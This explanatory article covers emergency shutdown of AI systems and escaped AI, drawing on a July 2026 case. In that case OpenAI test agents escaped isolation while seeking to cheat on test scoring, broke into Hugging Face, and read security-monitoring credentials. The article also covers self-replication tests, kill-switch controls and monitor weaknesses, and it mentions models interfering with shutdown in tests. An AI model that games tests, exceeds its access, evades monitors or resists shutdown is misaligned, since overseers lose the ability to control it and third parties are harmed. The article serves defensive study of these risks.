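# Emergency shutdown of AI systems and technical responses to an escaped AI

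## What an escaped AI is and what it needs to keep running

Emergency shutdown of an AI system means stopping it quickly because it is causing serious harm or because its operators no longer trust what it will do next. This is routine for most AI in use today because the company that runs the model can end the program. Shutdown is harder for an escaped AI, or rogue AI, which is an AI system running on computers that neither its developer nor any authorized operator controls. Escape is one form of loss of control, which covers any event in which an AI system acts outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend.

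People often use the term "kill switch" for mechanisms that have very little in common, from sending a command inside one company's software to disconnecting a power line. Nearly all of them work by taking away something the AI system needs to run.

### The parts of a running system

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of the file that holds them and enough hardware can run the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model to produce outputs, which is called inference, takes more hardware than storing it. Every new piece of text requires a huge number of multiplications with the weights, and the machine has to hold the weights in fast memory to do this at a useful speed. A model of that size needs several top-end AI chips working together, and the electricity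 to power and cool them.

A model alone only turns text or images into text. To act, it needs an agent harness, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and keeps records from one call to the next. The model and harness together make an agent. The harness needs a network connection to reach other computers, and often to reach the model, which may run on a different machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, includes similar components in its definition of self-replication. Under that definition, an agent has replicated itself when, without human supervision, it has put its weights, application code and supporting software onto other machines.

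The parts form a chain:

weights + chips + electricity → inference → agent harness → network → effects on the outside world

A copy of an escaped AI stops running if it loses its weights, its chips, its power, or the harness that calls the model. If it loses only its network connection, it may keep computing, but it can then affect only the machines on its side of the cut. Any of these losses affects only that copy and doesn't necessarily destroy it. After a power cut, for example, the weights are still on the drive, and the copy can run again when the power comes back.

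### Who holds the links

How hard a shutdown is depends mostly on who controls these parts, and here it matters a great deal where the model is running.

If a model misbehaves on its developer's own servers, the developer controls everything the model needs to run. The developer can end the program, lock the weights or unplug the machines, but may not know that anything is wrong. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, discusses this danger in Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written after OpenAI's test agents broke into another company in July 2026. Cotra describes a "rogue deployment", in which agents run covertly inside an AI company and compromise the systems that should detect them, and expected frontier agents to be capable of setting one up within about six months. This is one researcher's forecast, but it shows why a developer can possess the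 servers without fully controlling what runs on them.

An agent may also break into other people's systems while its model still runs at the developer. The developer can stop the agent completely by stopping inference. The victim can fix the vulnerability, cancel the stolen passwords and rebuild its machines, but it can't stop the agent from trying elsewhere, and it may not know whom to call.

The last possibility is an escape in the strict sense, in which a copy of the weights runs on someone else's hardware. The developer no longer controls anything that copy needs to keep running. Other people do, including the owner of the hardware, the electricity supplier and the network operators, but they may not know what the machine is running, and some may not want to help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy AI agents, concludes that once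 a population of self-copying agents is loose, no single party can enforce a shutdown across all the systems it occupies.

Getting that far is difficult for a leading model, because it would have to copy out its weights or recreate them, and then might need specialized infrastructure to run on, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The paper predicts that these barriers will fall as smaller models improve and inference gets cheaper. A system can also be only partly outside its developer's control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, includes the case of an authorized system that starts to acquire outside resources without permission, so the developer controls some links but not others.

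### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most thoroughly documented loss of control so far involved agents that reached outside systems from their developer's servers. In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had deliberately turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of what followed to an internal research model it never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

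OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but the agents got around the restrictions by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, worked on OpenAI's premises and read the agents' written reasoning. Many of the agents had test tasks with no legitimate solution, and the attack grew out of their search for a way to cheat. Hugging Face had inferred that they were after the answers, but the agents' reasoning pointed more to information about how the automated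 scorer worked.

The damage was serious but fairly narrow. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained administrator-level access to part of its systems, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions and lists five customer datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. All five appear to relate to the test or a similar one. OpenAI's running statement on the incident (2026) reports that four user accounts on four other online services were also affected. The agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI, where the secrets they could read included credentials for the company's security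 monitoring tool.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring system, a tool that uses language models to sort security signals. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, it could describe the kind of harness the attacker seemed to use but could not identify the model. The remaining agents lost their access on July 13, about two days after the first agent ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had already stopped at the same moment early on July 12. The investigators think some outside process, not the defenders, probably killed those runs.

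OpenAI, which could have stopped everything at once, found out much later. An alert flagged unusual activity in its own network on July 19 at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. By then, nearly twelve days had passed since the agents first reached the internet from the rebuilt test environment. On July 20 the two companies compared evidence and realized they were investigating the same event. By July 23 OpenAI had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were shut down and the models' weights were locked. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives.

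Most of the delay was in recognizing the problem. OpenAI had received an alert on June 27, but its on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that someone or something had taken over a software service in the test environment. They took the service offline and made repairs, and the cyber tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI now believes that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but the company had by then tuned its monitoring on that same behavior, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle something new.

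By the strict definition, this was not an escaped AI. Neither company has reported that a copy of the weights left OpenAI. The agents did leave small programs running on Hugging Face's machines and used a third party's cloud workload as a base, but these programs fetched their instructions from elsewhere, and the model producing the instructions ran at OpenAI throughout. OpenAI could therefore have ended the attack by stopping inference, even during the days when it did not know about the attack. OpenAI described the episode as a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

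### Why switching off one model may not be enough

A harness typically sends text to a model at a network address and receives text back, so it can generally work with different companies' models. Switching models can be as simple as entering a new address and access key, although a harness built around one model may work less well with another.

Hugging Face made such a change during its own response to the attack. It first tried to analyze the attack with leading models that other companies host, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, so its developer cannot switch off every copy.

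An escaped agent's harness could do the same. If a developer shuts down the model the agent has been using, the harness still has its instructions, records, tools and any passwords it has collected, and a new model can continue from there. The old model's skill and any tendencies produced by its training do not carry over, so the replacement may be weaker or may refuse the work. Shutting down the original model is therefore still worth doing, and it might be enough to stop an agent that depended on one exceptional model, but it does not prove that the agent is gone.

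The July incident offers some evidence that what one model leaves behind can be useful to another. On July 19, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. This was not a full case of a harness switching models, because both models belonged to OpenAI and no harness was searching for a replacement model. A thorough shutdown has to deal with the harness, its records and any stolen credentials as well as the weights.

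### Containment and eradication

"Stopping" an escaped AI can mean containing it or eradicating it. Containment keeps the AI from spreading or coordinating, though copies of it may survive. Eradication removes every running and stored copy.

Hugging Face reported that it had eradicated the attacker's foothold in its clusters. A company can reasonably make that claim about its own network, because it knows which machines it has and can rebuild them, but nobody has a list of every machine in the world. Even within one company, the search can take time. On July 29, six days after reporting that the research models were shut down, OpenAI identified another version from the same family and shut it down too. Eradicating an open-weight model is impossible in practice, because it would mean finding and deleting a file that many people lawfully hold. For an AI that has spread beyond a few known machines,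 containment is probably the most anyone could expect at first, and how long it stays achievable depends on how fast the copies multiply.

### The means of stopping, from local to global

The available measures differ in which link they cut, who has to cooperate, and how much else they stop. A developer that shuts down its own program may inconvenience its customers, but shutting down a power grid or a country's internet stops hospitals and banks along with the AI.

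| Means | What it takes away | Who has to act | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own controls | Inference and access to the weights | The developer | Copies on servers the developer controls |
| Legal duties and orders | Nothing directly; they compel whoever holds a link to cut it | Lawmakers, regulators, courts | Companies and hardware within a jurisdiction |
| Controls built into chips | Use of the chips | Chip makers, and governments that require the controls | Only chips that contain the mechanism |
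| Cutting power to data centers | Electricity | Data center operators, utilities, governments | Everything in the building, related or not |
| Cutting internet connections | The network | Network operators, governments | A site, a country or more, though copies may keep running behind the cut |
| High-altitude nuclear explosion | Power grids and some electronics | A state with nuclear weapons | A large region |
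| AI built to remove the escaped one | Running copies, stored weights and harnesses | Whoever builds and releases it | Any machine it can enter |

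## How fast and how completely a shutdown must work

If an escaped AI can copy itself, the success of a shutdown depends mostly on how many copies exist when people act and how many of them people miss. Suppose the number of copies doubles at a steady pace. Then

N = N0 × 2^(T/d)

where N0 is the number of copies at the start, T is the delay before the shutdown takes effect, d is the time the copies take to double, and N is the number people then have to deal with. The delay includes noticing that something is wrong, working out what it is, getting permission and carrying out the shutdown.

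If an escaped AI has 10 copies and their number doubles every 12 hours, there will be 640 copies after 72 hours. Both starting numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A shutdown that removes 99% of the 640 copies leaves about 6. Those would grow back to 640 after between six and seven doublings, which takes about 80 hours, or a little over three days.

Removing the same percentage of copies is much more likely to eliminate them all if it happens early. Removing 99.9% of 640 copies would leave fewer than one on average, so it would have a fair chance of eliminating every copy. Five days later there would be about 655,000 copies, and removing 99.9% would leave about 655.

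Real shutdown delays vary a lot. At OpenAI in July 2026, nearly twelve days passed between when the agents first reached the internet and when the shutdown began. Those agents were not spreading copies of their model, but in twelve days a population of copies that doubled every 12 hours would grow almost 17-million-fold, if it never ran out of machines. Responders can act much faster once they know about a problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered on July 28 that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organizations, and contained the incident within about an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. A population doubling every 12 hours would grow little in an hour, so most of the danger lies in the time before anyone notices.

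### Removing copies faster than they appear

A single sweep reduces the number of copies only temporarily. For the number to keep falling, people have to keep removing copies faster than the survivors make new ones. If both rates are steady, people must remove half of the existing copies in less time than the copies would take to double if left alone. In the example, that means less than 12 hours.

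Companies deal with ordinary intruders far more slowly than that. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by the safety group Palisade Research, cites a median of 10 days just to detect one. If AI copies took as long to find and were then removed immediately, their population would shrink only if it took more than 10 days to double. However, a machine running a large model may well be easier to spot than an ordinary intruder.

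Stored weights make this harder because a copy can restart from them later. They do not count toward N, and they produce no noticeable traffic or processor load. A lasting shutdown has to delete them too, or make sure nothing can start them. Neither is possible with an open-weight model. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, without being prompted to, instead of copying them from the machine it was on. With an open-weight model, the realistic aim is to make the running copies lose machines faster than they gain them.

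### What slows growth in practice

The doubling time depends on how quickly copies can get new machines, and machines that can run a large model are hard to get. The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's tests has about 119 GB of weights and ran on two top-end AI chips. Smaller models ran on a single chip. Few servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips, and Palisade thinks finding ones an AI could also break into is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

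Palisade puts the price of renting the hardware at $1–2 an hour for the single-chip models and $5–8 for the larger one. At those rates, 640 copies would cost roughly $15,000–31,000 a day for a single-chip model and $77,000–123,000 for the larger one, and the cost would double each time the number of copies doubled. The AI would also need a way to pay and sometimes proof of identity. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian account of TechCrunch's reporting, lists lasting access to servers and the money to pay for them as significant obstacles.

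An AI could steal computing power instead of renting it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a worm designed to do its reasoning on the machines it had broken into, so an extra infection cost its operator nothing. Anthropic's researchers raise two other possibilities, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. An AI could use stolen credentials to run on a commercial AI service, or it could sell inference from hijacked devices to cover its costs. However, owners can take their machines back, and providers can cancel stolen credentials.

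Detection also slows an AI's spread. A cloud provider can see a customer's payments, network traffic and chip use, and it can suspend an account over a stolen card without knowing that an AI is running the account. Copying a large model is conspicuous too. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new machine to walking through a china store swinging a ball and chain. His argument is strongest for ordinary office networks, since, as Palisade points out, transfers of that size are routine where people work with AI models all day. An AI could spread more slowly to attract less attention, but that would give defenders more time.

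Most of these limits are absent inside an AI company, where the chips are already running and someone else pays for them. Albeu reports that Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorized copying may be more likely in an environment already set up to run powerful models.

### What tests show about self-replication

In its 2024 "rogue replication" threat model, METR described AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Meanwhile, companies were giving this threat less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. By Palisade's account, the 2024 version downgraded it to a checkpoint and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI also moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds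 up releases.

Meanwhile, models got better at replicating themselves. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, splits replication into obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. Given ten tries at each task, the best model succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 task families. Every model failed the identity check, and they struggled to set up copies that would last. AISI argues that a model that can't do every part probably can't replicate, but doesn't claim that a model that can do each part separately could combine them.

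AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It found no evidence that models were trying to replicate spontaneously, and judged them "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions" (quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*). *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) also found significant obstacles to making copies that persist, including models losing track of context.

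In tests that Palisade published in May 2026, an agent had to both break into a server and leave a working model there. Claude Opus 4.6 managed this in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead. The open-weight models copied themselves, and the best succeeded in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, each copy set up the next, spreading across four machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes. However, the targets were easy, since each had a planted flaw and no defenses, and the agents knew which machine to attack.

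Guan and colleagues tested a worm that had to work out more for itself. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines with planted but realistic weaknesses, and in seven days it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. All the copies used a shared pool of chips that the researchers supplied, so the worm might have spread more slowly without it. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

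Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They expect an AI running on household devices to double in a matter of days. In October they estimated that models small enough for such devices could have the skill to replicate themselves by the end of 2026, but they had not shown one doing it. GLM-5.2 spread a working model to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. But GLM-5.2 itself was far too big for the devices and ran on a separate server, and the model it installed was much smaller, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

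These results give very different doubling times. Palisade's public simulator, described in The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. If it started from one copy, the number doubled about every 53 minutes. However, the simulator assumes an endless supply of easy targets, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the number of machines grew from one to about 21 in a week, an average of one doubling every 38 hours.

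| Basis | Doubling time | 10 copies after 72 hours | Time to recover from losing 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's simulator, in The Decoder | 53 minutes | More than all the computers in the world | 6 hours |
| The worked example | 12 hours (assumed) | 640 | 80 hours |
| Test network of Guan and colleagues | 38 hours | About 37 | 10 to 11 days |
| Household devices, after Zhou and Freeman | 3 days (assumed from "days") | 20 | 20 days |

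The top row could not hold for long, because the machines would run out. The lower rows look more plausible for the near future, and at those speeds a response that takes a few days could still work. All the rows are projections. In October 2026, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed a full escape as hypothetical, although AI agents had by then broken out of test environments and into other people's systems.

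### What happened with worms and botnets

The closest real precedents are worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, and botnets, networks of hijacked machines under one operator's control. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, was both. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) cites reports of 7 to 15 million infected machines.

Security companies and other organizations formed the Conficker Working Group to fight the Conficker worm. They took over the internet addresses where the worm looked for instructions and pointed them at their own servers, a technique known as sinkholing. The containment worked, and the attackers eventually abandoned the botnet. But more than five million computers were still infected in early 2011, when the group called cleaning up infected machines its biggest failure.

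*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten) found that nearly a million machines still carried the Conficker worm six years after the sinkholing, around 7–14% of the early estimates, though the counting methods differ. About 284,000 of them also carried GameOver Zeus, another botnet that had already lost its operators. Several countries had set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found no evidence that the leading efforts had made a difference, according to The Register (2015). One internet provider contacted the same customer 36 times, and the infection came back each time (CIO, *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*). Conficker was still spreading in 2017, when the security firm Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million infections (CyberScoop, *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*).

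The Emotet clean-up was much faster. In January 2021 police and prosecutors from eight countries, coordinated by the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust, seized the servers that controlled the botnet. The US Justice Department put the number of infected computers at more than 1.6 million. German police used the captured servers to send those machines an update that removed Emotet on April 25, so the operation took about three months. It cleaned almost every infected machine still in contact with the servers. But the malware's code survived, and in November 2021 another botnet began installing Emotet on new machines.

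The Conficker and Emotet clean-ups relied on cutting the malware off from outside orders, which made the leftover infections far less dangerous. An escaped AI might not depend on such orders, because a leftover copy with its own model and harness could carry on by itself. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that surviving copies share out the work of lost ones and can retake machines that people have cleaned. Software updates would also help less against this worm. One update closed the flaw that Conficker mainly used to spread, but this worm works out a new attack for each target, and it exploited three flaws published after its model's training had ended. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that dividing up networks, isolating infected machines, canceling credentials and patching would all still interrupt the worm's spread.

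In other ways, a large model would be easier to remove than Conficker, which fit on a USB stick and ran unnoticed on old home computers whose owners had little reason to care. The machines that can run a large model are expensive, and most belong to organizations that would notice if someone else were using them. A security expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* makes the same objection to the comparison, and thinks the most powerful models currently need too many resources to replicate themselves.

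This advantage is smaller for smaller models. The Kimwolf botnet had more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, and Anthropic's researchers have run a mid-sized model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. At the speed they measured, the boxes would need about 43 minutes to write 750 words. People would have plenty of time to respond to an AI that slow, but it would be running on neglected household devices that nobody feels responsible for cleaning. Zhou and Freeman recommend making devices harder to infect and preparing for replicators that never go away.

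## How a developer shuts down a model it still controls

Shutdown is easiest while the model still runs on its developer's servers, before there are any outside copies to chase. The developer can then choose how much to stop, from one customer's session to every copy of the model. Some laws and bills would make such controls compulsory, but developers also have their own reasons to build them. The main ones, roughly from mildest to most drastic, are:

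| Control | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the model's output | Fast or large-scale work | Every agent, with all its access |
| Suspend accounts | Requests from those customers | The same model for everyone else |
| Disable tools or capabilities | Actions that need those tools | The model and its other tools |
| Revoke credentials | Use of known passwords and keys | Access through credentials nobody has found |
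| Block network access | Contact with machines beyond the block | Everything inside the block |
| Stop inference on every cluster (group of linked machines) | All the model's output | Programs the agents left elsewhere |
| Halt training | Changes to the model, and its actions during training | Finished versions of the model |
| Preserve weights and logs | Nothing, but it protects the evidence | Nothing, though the stored weights can run again |

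### What each control involves

A developer can slow a model's output by lowering a customer's limit on words per minute or requests per hour. This gives staff time to investigate a problem, but a slow agent can still do serious damage, because a command that deletes a database is only a few words long.

Businesses that use agents can also get controls narrower than a full account suspension. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a "session quarantine", which suspends one troublesome task without crashing the agent. Staff can resume the task once they fix the problem, or may be able to undo its changes to files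 and databases.

The harness runs an agent's tools, so a developer can remove a tool, such as the web browser, without changing the model. This is more reliable than telling the agent to stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools.

Credentials are harder to take away completely. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in July 2026 agents obtained the key that an internal service used to sign administrator passes, so they could make new passes themselves. Canceling individual passes would have achieved little while the agents still had the key.

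Network blocks fail if they miss an indirect route. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes how an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside chatbot on September 20. The agent used a gap in the company's filtering of DNS, the directory that turns names such as example.com into numerical internet addresses. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers, either of which should close that route.

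Models can also cause trouble while they are still in training, as the September incident shows. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, often with working tools, and the training adjusts its weights according to how well it did. Developers save copies of the model during training and can resume from the latest one, so a halt mainly delays them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused this kind of training for two weeks for models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, SecurityWeek reported. After the September incident, it paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The security upgrades it had made after July had not been enough, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

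Staff have to start preserving evidence early, including the model's weights, because rebuilding a compromised machine can destroy whatever is on it. OpenAI moved the July models into restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the keys.

### Which control to use first

In July, OpenAI worked roughly from narrow controls to wide ones. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six workloads that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts they had made, and disabled 311 software repositories they had used to pass messages. The same day, OpenAI blocked the cybersecurity test from running and cut off outbound network access for the research workloads. It did not fully stop the main model until July 25, six days after the alert.

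Starting with narrow steps limits disruption, which makes sense for a faulty customer-service agent. But if an agent might be copying its weights to outside machines, starting narrow is dangerous because each step that fails gives it more time. In that case the developer should stop inference first and investigate afterwards. A false alarm would interrupt service for a few hours, but waiting that long to act could let a copy reach machines where none of these controls work.

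### Where a shutdown breaks

Engineers design large online services to survive breakdowns. If a machine stops responding, other software starts a replacement or sends the work elsewhere, which is called failover. That software responds to a deliberate shutdown the same way unless someone changes its instructions. Staff therefore have to set the target number of running copies of the model to zero before they stop the copies.

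This kind of automation can cause trouble even after a successful pause. In one outage that OpenAI described on its status page, a protective mechanism had paused some of the software that assigns computing capacity to models, but other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once, and more requests than usual failed for about 30 minutes. After an emergency stop, a similar queue could contain restarts, and ending the pause could then bring back the models that staff had just shut down.

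A restart can also bring back an attacker's software. In July, agents replaced a trusted software package in an internal OpenAI store with their own version. A test machine that started or restarted with that package could have run the agents' code automatically, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

Some authorized copies of a model run on other companies' machines. For example, Amazon and Google offer Anthropic's Claude models through their clouds. The developer may need the cloud company's staff to stop those copies, and arranging that can take time. In one outage covered by BTW Media, OpenAI announced about 73 minutes after opening the incident that it was putting a fix in place with an outside infrastructure provider. That was a repair, but a shutdown could also require contacting an outside provider. Contracts can specify in advance whom the developer should call and how quickly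 the cloud company must act.

Copies of a model in the developer's own research department are easy to miss. DW noted in its coverage of the July incident that a kill switch in released products would not stop a model still in testing. Research workloads also often lack the safeguards the developer uses for customers. The extra version OpenAI found on July 29 had little traffic, which may be why it was overlooked. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task.

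Stopping a model doesn't cancel the instructions it has already sent. Suppose a company's payment agent tells a bank to transfer $50,000, and the developer stops the model one second later. The bank has a valid instruction and will carry it out. To stop the transfer, someone has to reach the bank before the money moves. After that, the company can only ask for it back. If the agent stopped before recording the payment, it may pay the same bill again when restarted. A common solution is to give each payment instruction a unique number so that the bank can reject duplicates.

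Programs that an agent has installed elsewhere can also keep running after the agent is shut down. One that the July agents left on Hugging Face's machines checked for new commands every five seconds, and it would have kept checking until someone removed it.

Other services may also depend on the model or on the machines it shares. OpenAI (2026) reports that a faulty settings update disrupted an internal login service on July 25, 2026, and users of ChatGPT, Codex and its developer platform saw errors for 51 minutes and then for another 34. Moving users to a different model or cluster can cause a second failure. In another outage, OpenAI found that a routing change had overloaded some of its resources with traffic.

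A long shutdown would affect customers most. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that workflows built on a model could be disrupted overnight. Small companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. The developer may also use the model for its own security monitoring, which will stop when the model does unless the developer has another model ready.

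Some customers want protection against a shutdown. A paper publicized by the University of Surrey recommends that the UK run frontier AI locally to guard against a "foreign kill switch" and negotiate guarantees of access between governments. Local copies would keep British services running, but the developer might not be able to stop them alone.

### A stop that works without the model's cooperation

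In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The developer must therefore be able to stop a model through machines, accounts and networks that the model cannot change, without needing the model to do anything. Keeping these controls out of a model's reach takes some care. The July agents, for example, could read credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice in interim guidance for organizations that run AI agents. It published the guidance on August 20, 2026, after several incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC says organizations should always be able to "pull the plug" on their agents immediately, and warns that this may take more than stopping the AI process. It says they also need controls that quickly restrict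 network access and cut the connection between the agents and the machines running the model, as Turner reported in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Cutting that connection leaves the harness with no model to call, and restricting network access makes it harder for the harness to find another one.

Much of the NCSC's other advice would make a stop faster or more complete. Each agent should have its own identity, so that staff can cut it off without locking out people or other systems. Credentials should expire as soon as practical, which limits the damage from any that staff fail to revoke. Named people should be responsible for each agent's activity, and organizations may want to start by running experiments during office hours, when more people are watching. The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to tell whose agent is contacting them. That would have helped Hugging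 Face in July, when it could see the attack but did not know whom to call.

The NCSC plans to replace this provisional guidance with a formal version. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in a separate NCSC statement that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

### What developers have promised

OpenAI made its most specific commitments in its August report on the July incident. Its monitoring system reads models' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page, and its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", as quoted by Axios. The 30-minute limit covers the decision to pause, but not the time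 needed to stop every copy afterwards.

The September 20 incident tested these arrangements less than a month later. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. But the training run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff confused about whether it should have been stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

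In July, most of OpenAI's delay came from being slow to recognize the problem. In September, better monitoring helped it notice within 20 minutes, but it then needed about two and a half hours to stop a single training run. OpenAI has tried to shorten that second delay by revising its response procedures. It also found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, some of which its monitoring system had rated as less severe than it should have. Some alerts were treated as failed attempts because the agent did not get the information it was looking for, even though its requests had gone out.

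OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic has focused more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown, according to Axios. Its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, now an older model, describes monitoring that can flag suspicious behavior, delay risky actions and alert people. Anthropic tested the monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight of them all ten times. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. A fast shutdown is of little use if monitoring fails to raise the alert that should trigger it.

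### If attackers seize the shutdown mechanism

A mechanism that can stop every copy of a widely used model is an attractive target. Extortionists or a hostile government could use it to cut off millions of people from the model, and a rogue AI agent could use it to switch off the model monitoring that agent. Attackers might not have to break in if they could fake an alarm well enough that staff stop the model themselves.

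If the shutdown mechanism can only stop systems, an attacker who misuses it can do limited damage. The attacker causes an outage but doesn't gain a copy of the model, and the developer can restart it because the weights survive. Deleting weights should therefore need a separate, slower procedure. The developer can also let any member of the response team stop one agent or test but require two people to approve a company-wide stop. The second approval takes some time, so both people have to be reachable day and night. Restarting should need at least as much approval as stopping, or an attacker could undo the shutdown.

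The risk of misuse justifies guarding the shutdown mechanism closely, but with these precautions it is a weak reason to go without one. A developer without one would have to improvise a shutdown during an attack, possibly on systems the attacker already controls.

### What a drill has to measure

In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro. Kiteworks had forecast 60%.

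Homeland Security News Wire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organization tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost its access and stopped acting. The drill should include agents working as a team, since the July agents acted together in ways that tests of single agents might have missed. A useful drill for a developer would also include its cloud partners and research clusters, with automatic failover switched on.

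The time to stop should be measured from the first sign of trouble to the last output from any copy. If a drill stops 1,990 of 2,000 copies in four minutes but takes three hours to stop the other ten, the time to stop is three hours, because any of the ten could still have been acting. Recording the time for detection, decision and execution separately helps, because delays in each have different remedies.

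The second measure is the share of copies that the stop order reaches. Staff can't measure this from the list they use to send the order, because a copy missing from the list would also be missing from the count. They need an independent check, such as chip activity across all clusters. Another team could also start a few harmless copies in unlisted places before the drill and see whether the responders find them. The drill should also count payments or other instructions that went through after the stop.

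The last is the time it takes to restore service safely, including checks for duplicate payments and altered software. People will hesitate to stop a model if they don't know whether it will be back in an hour or in two weeks.

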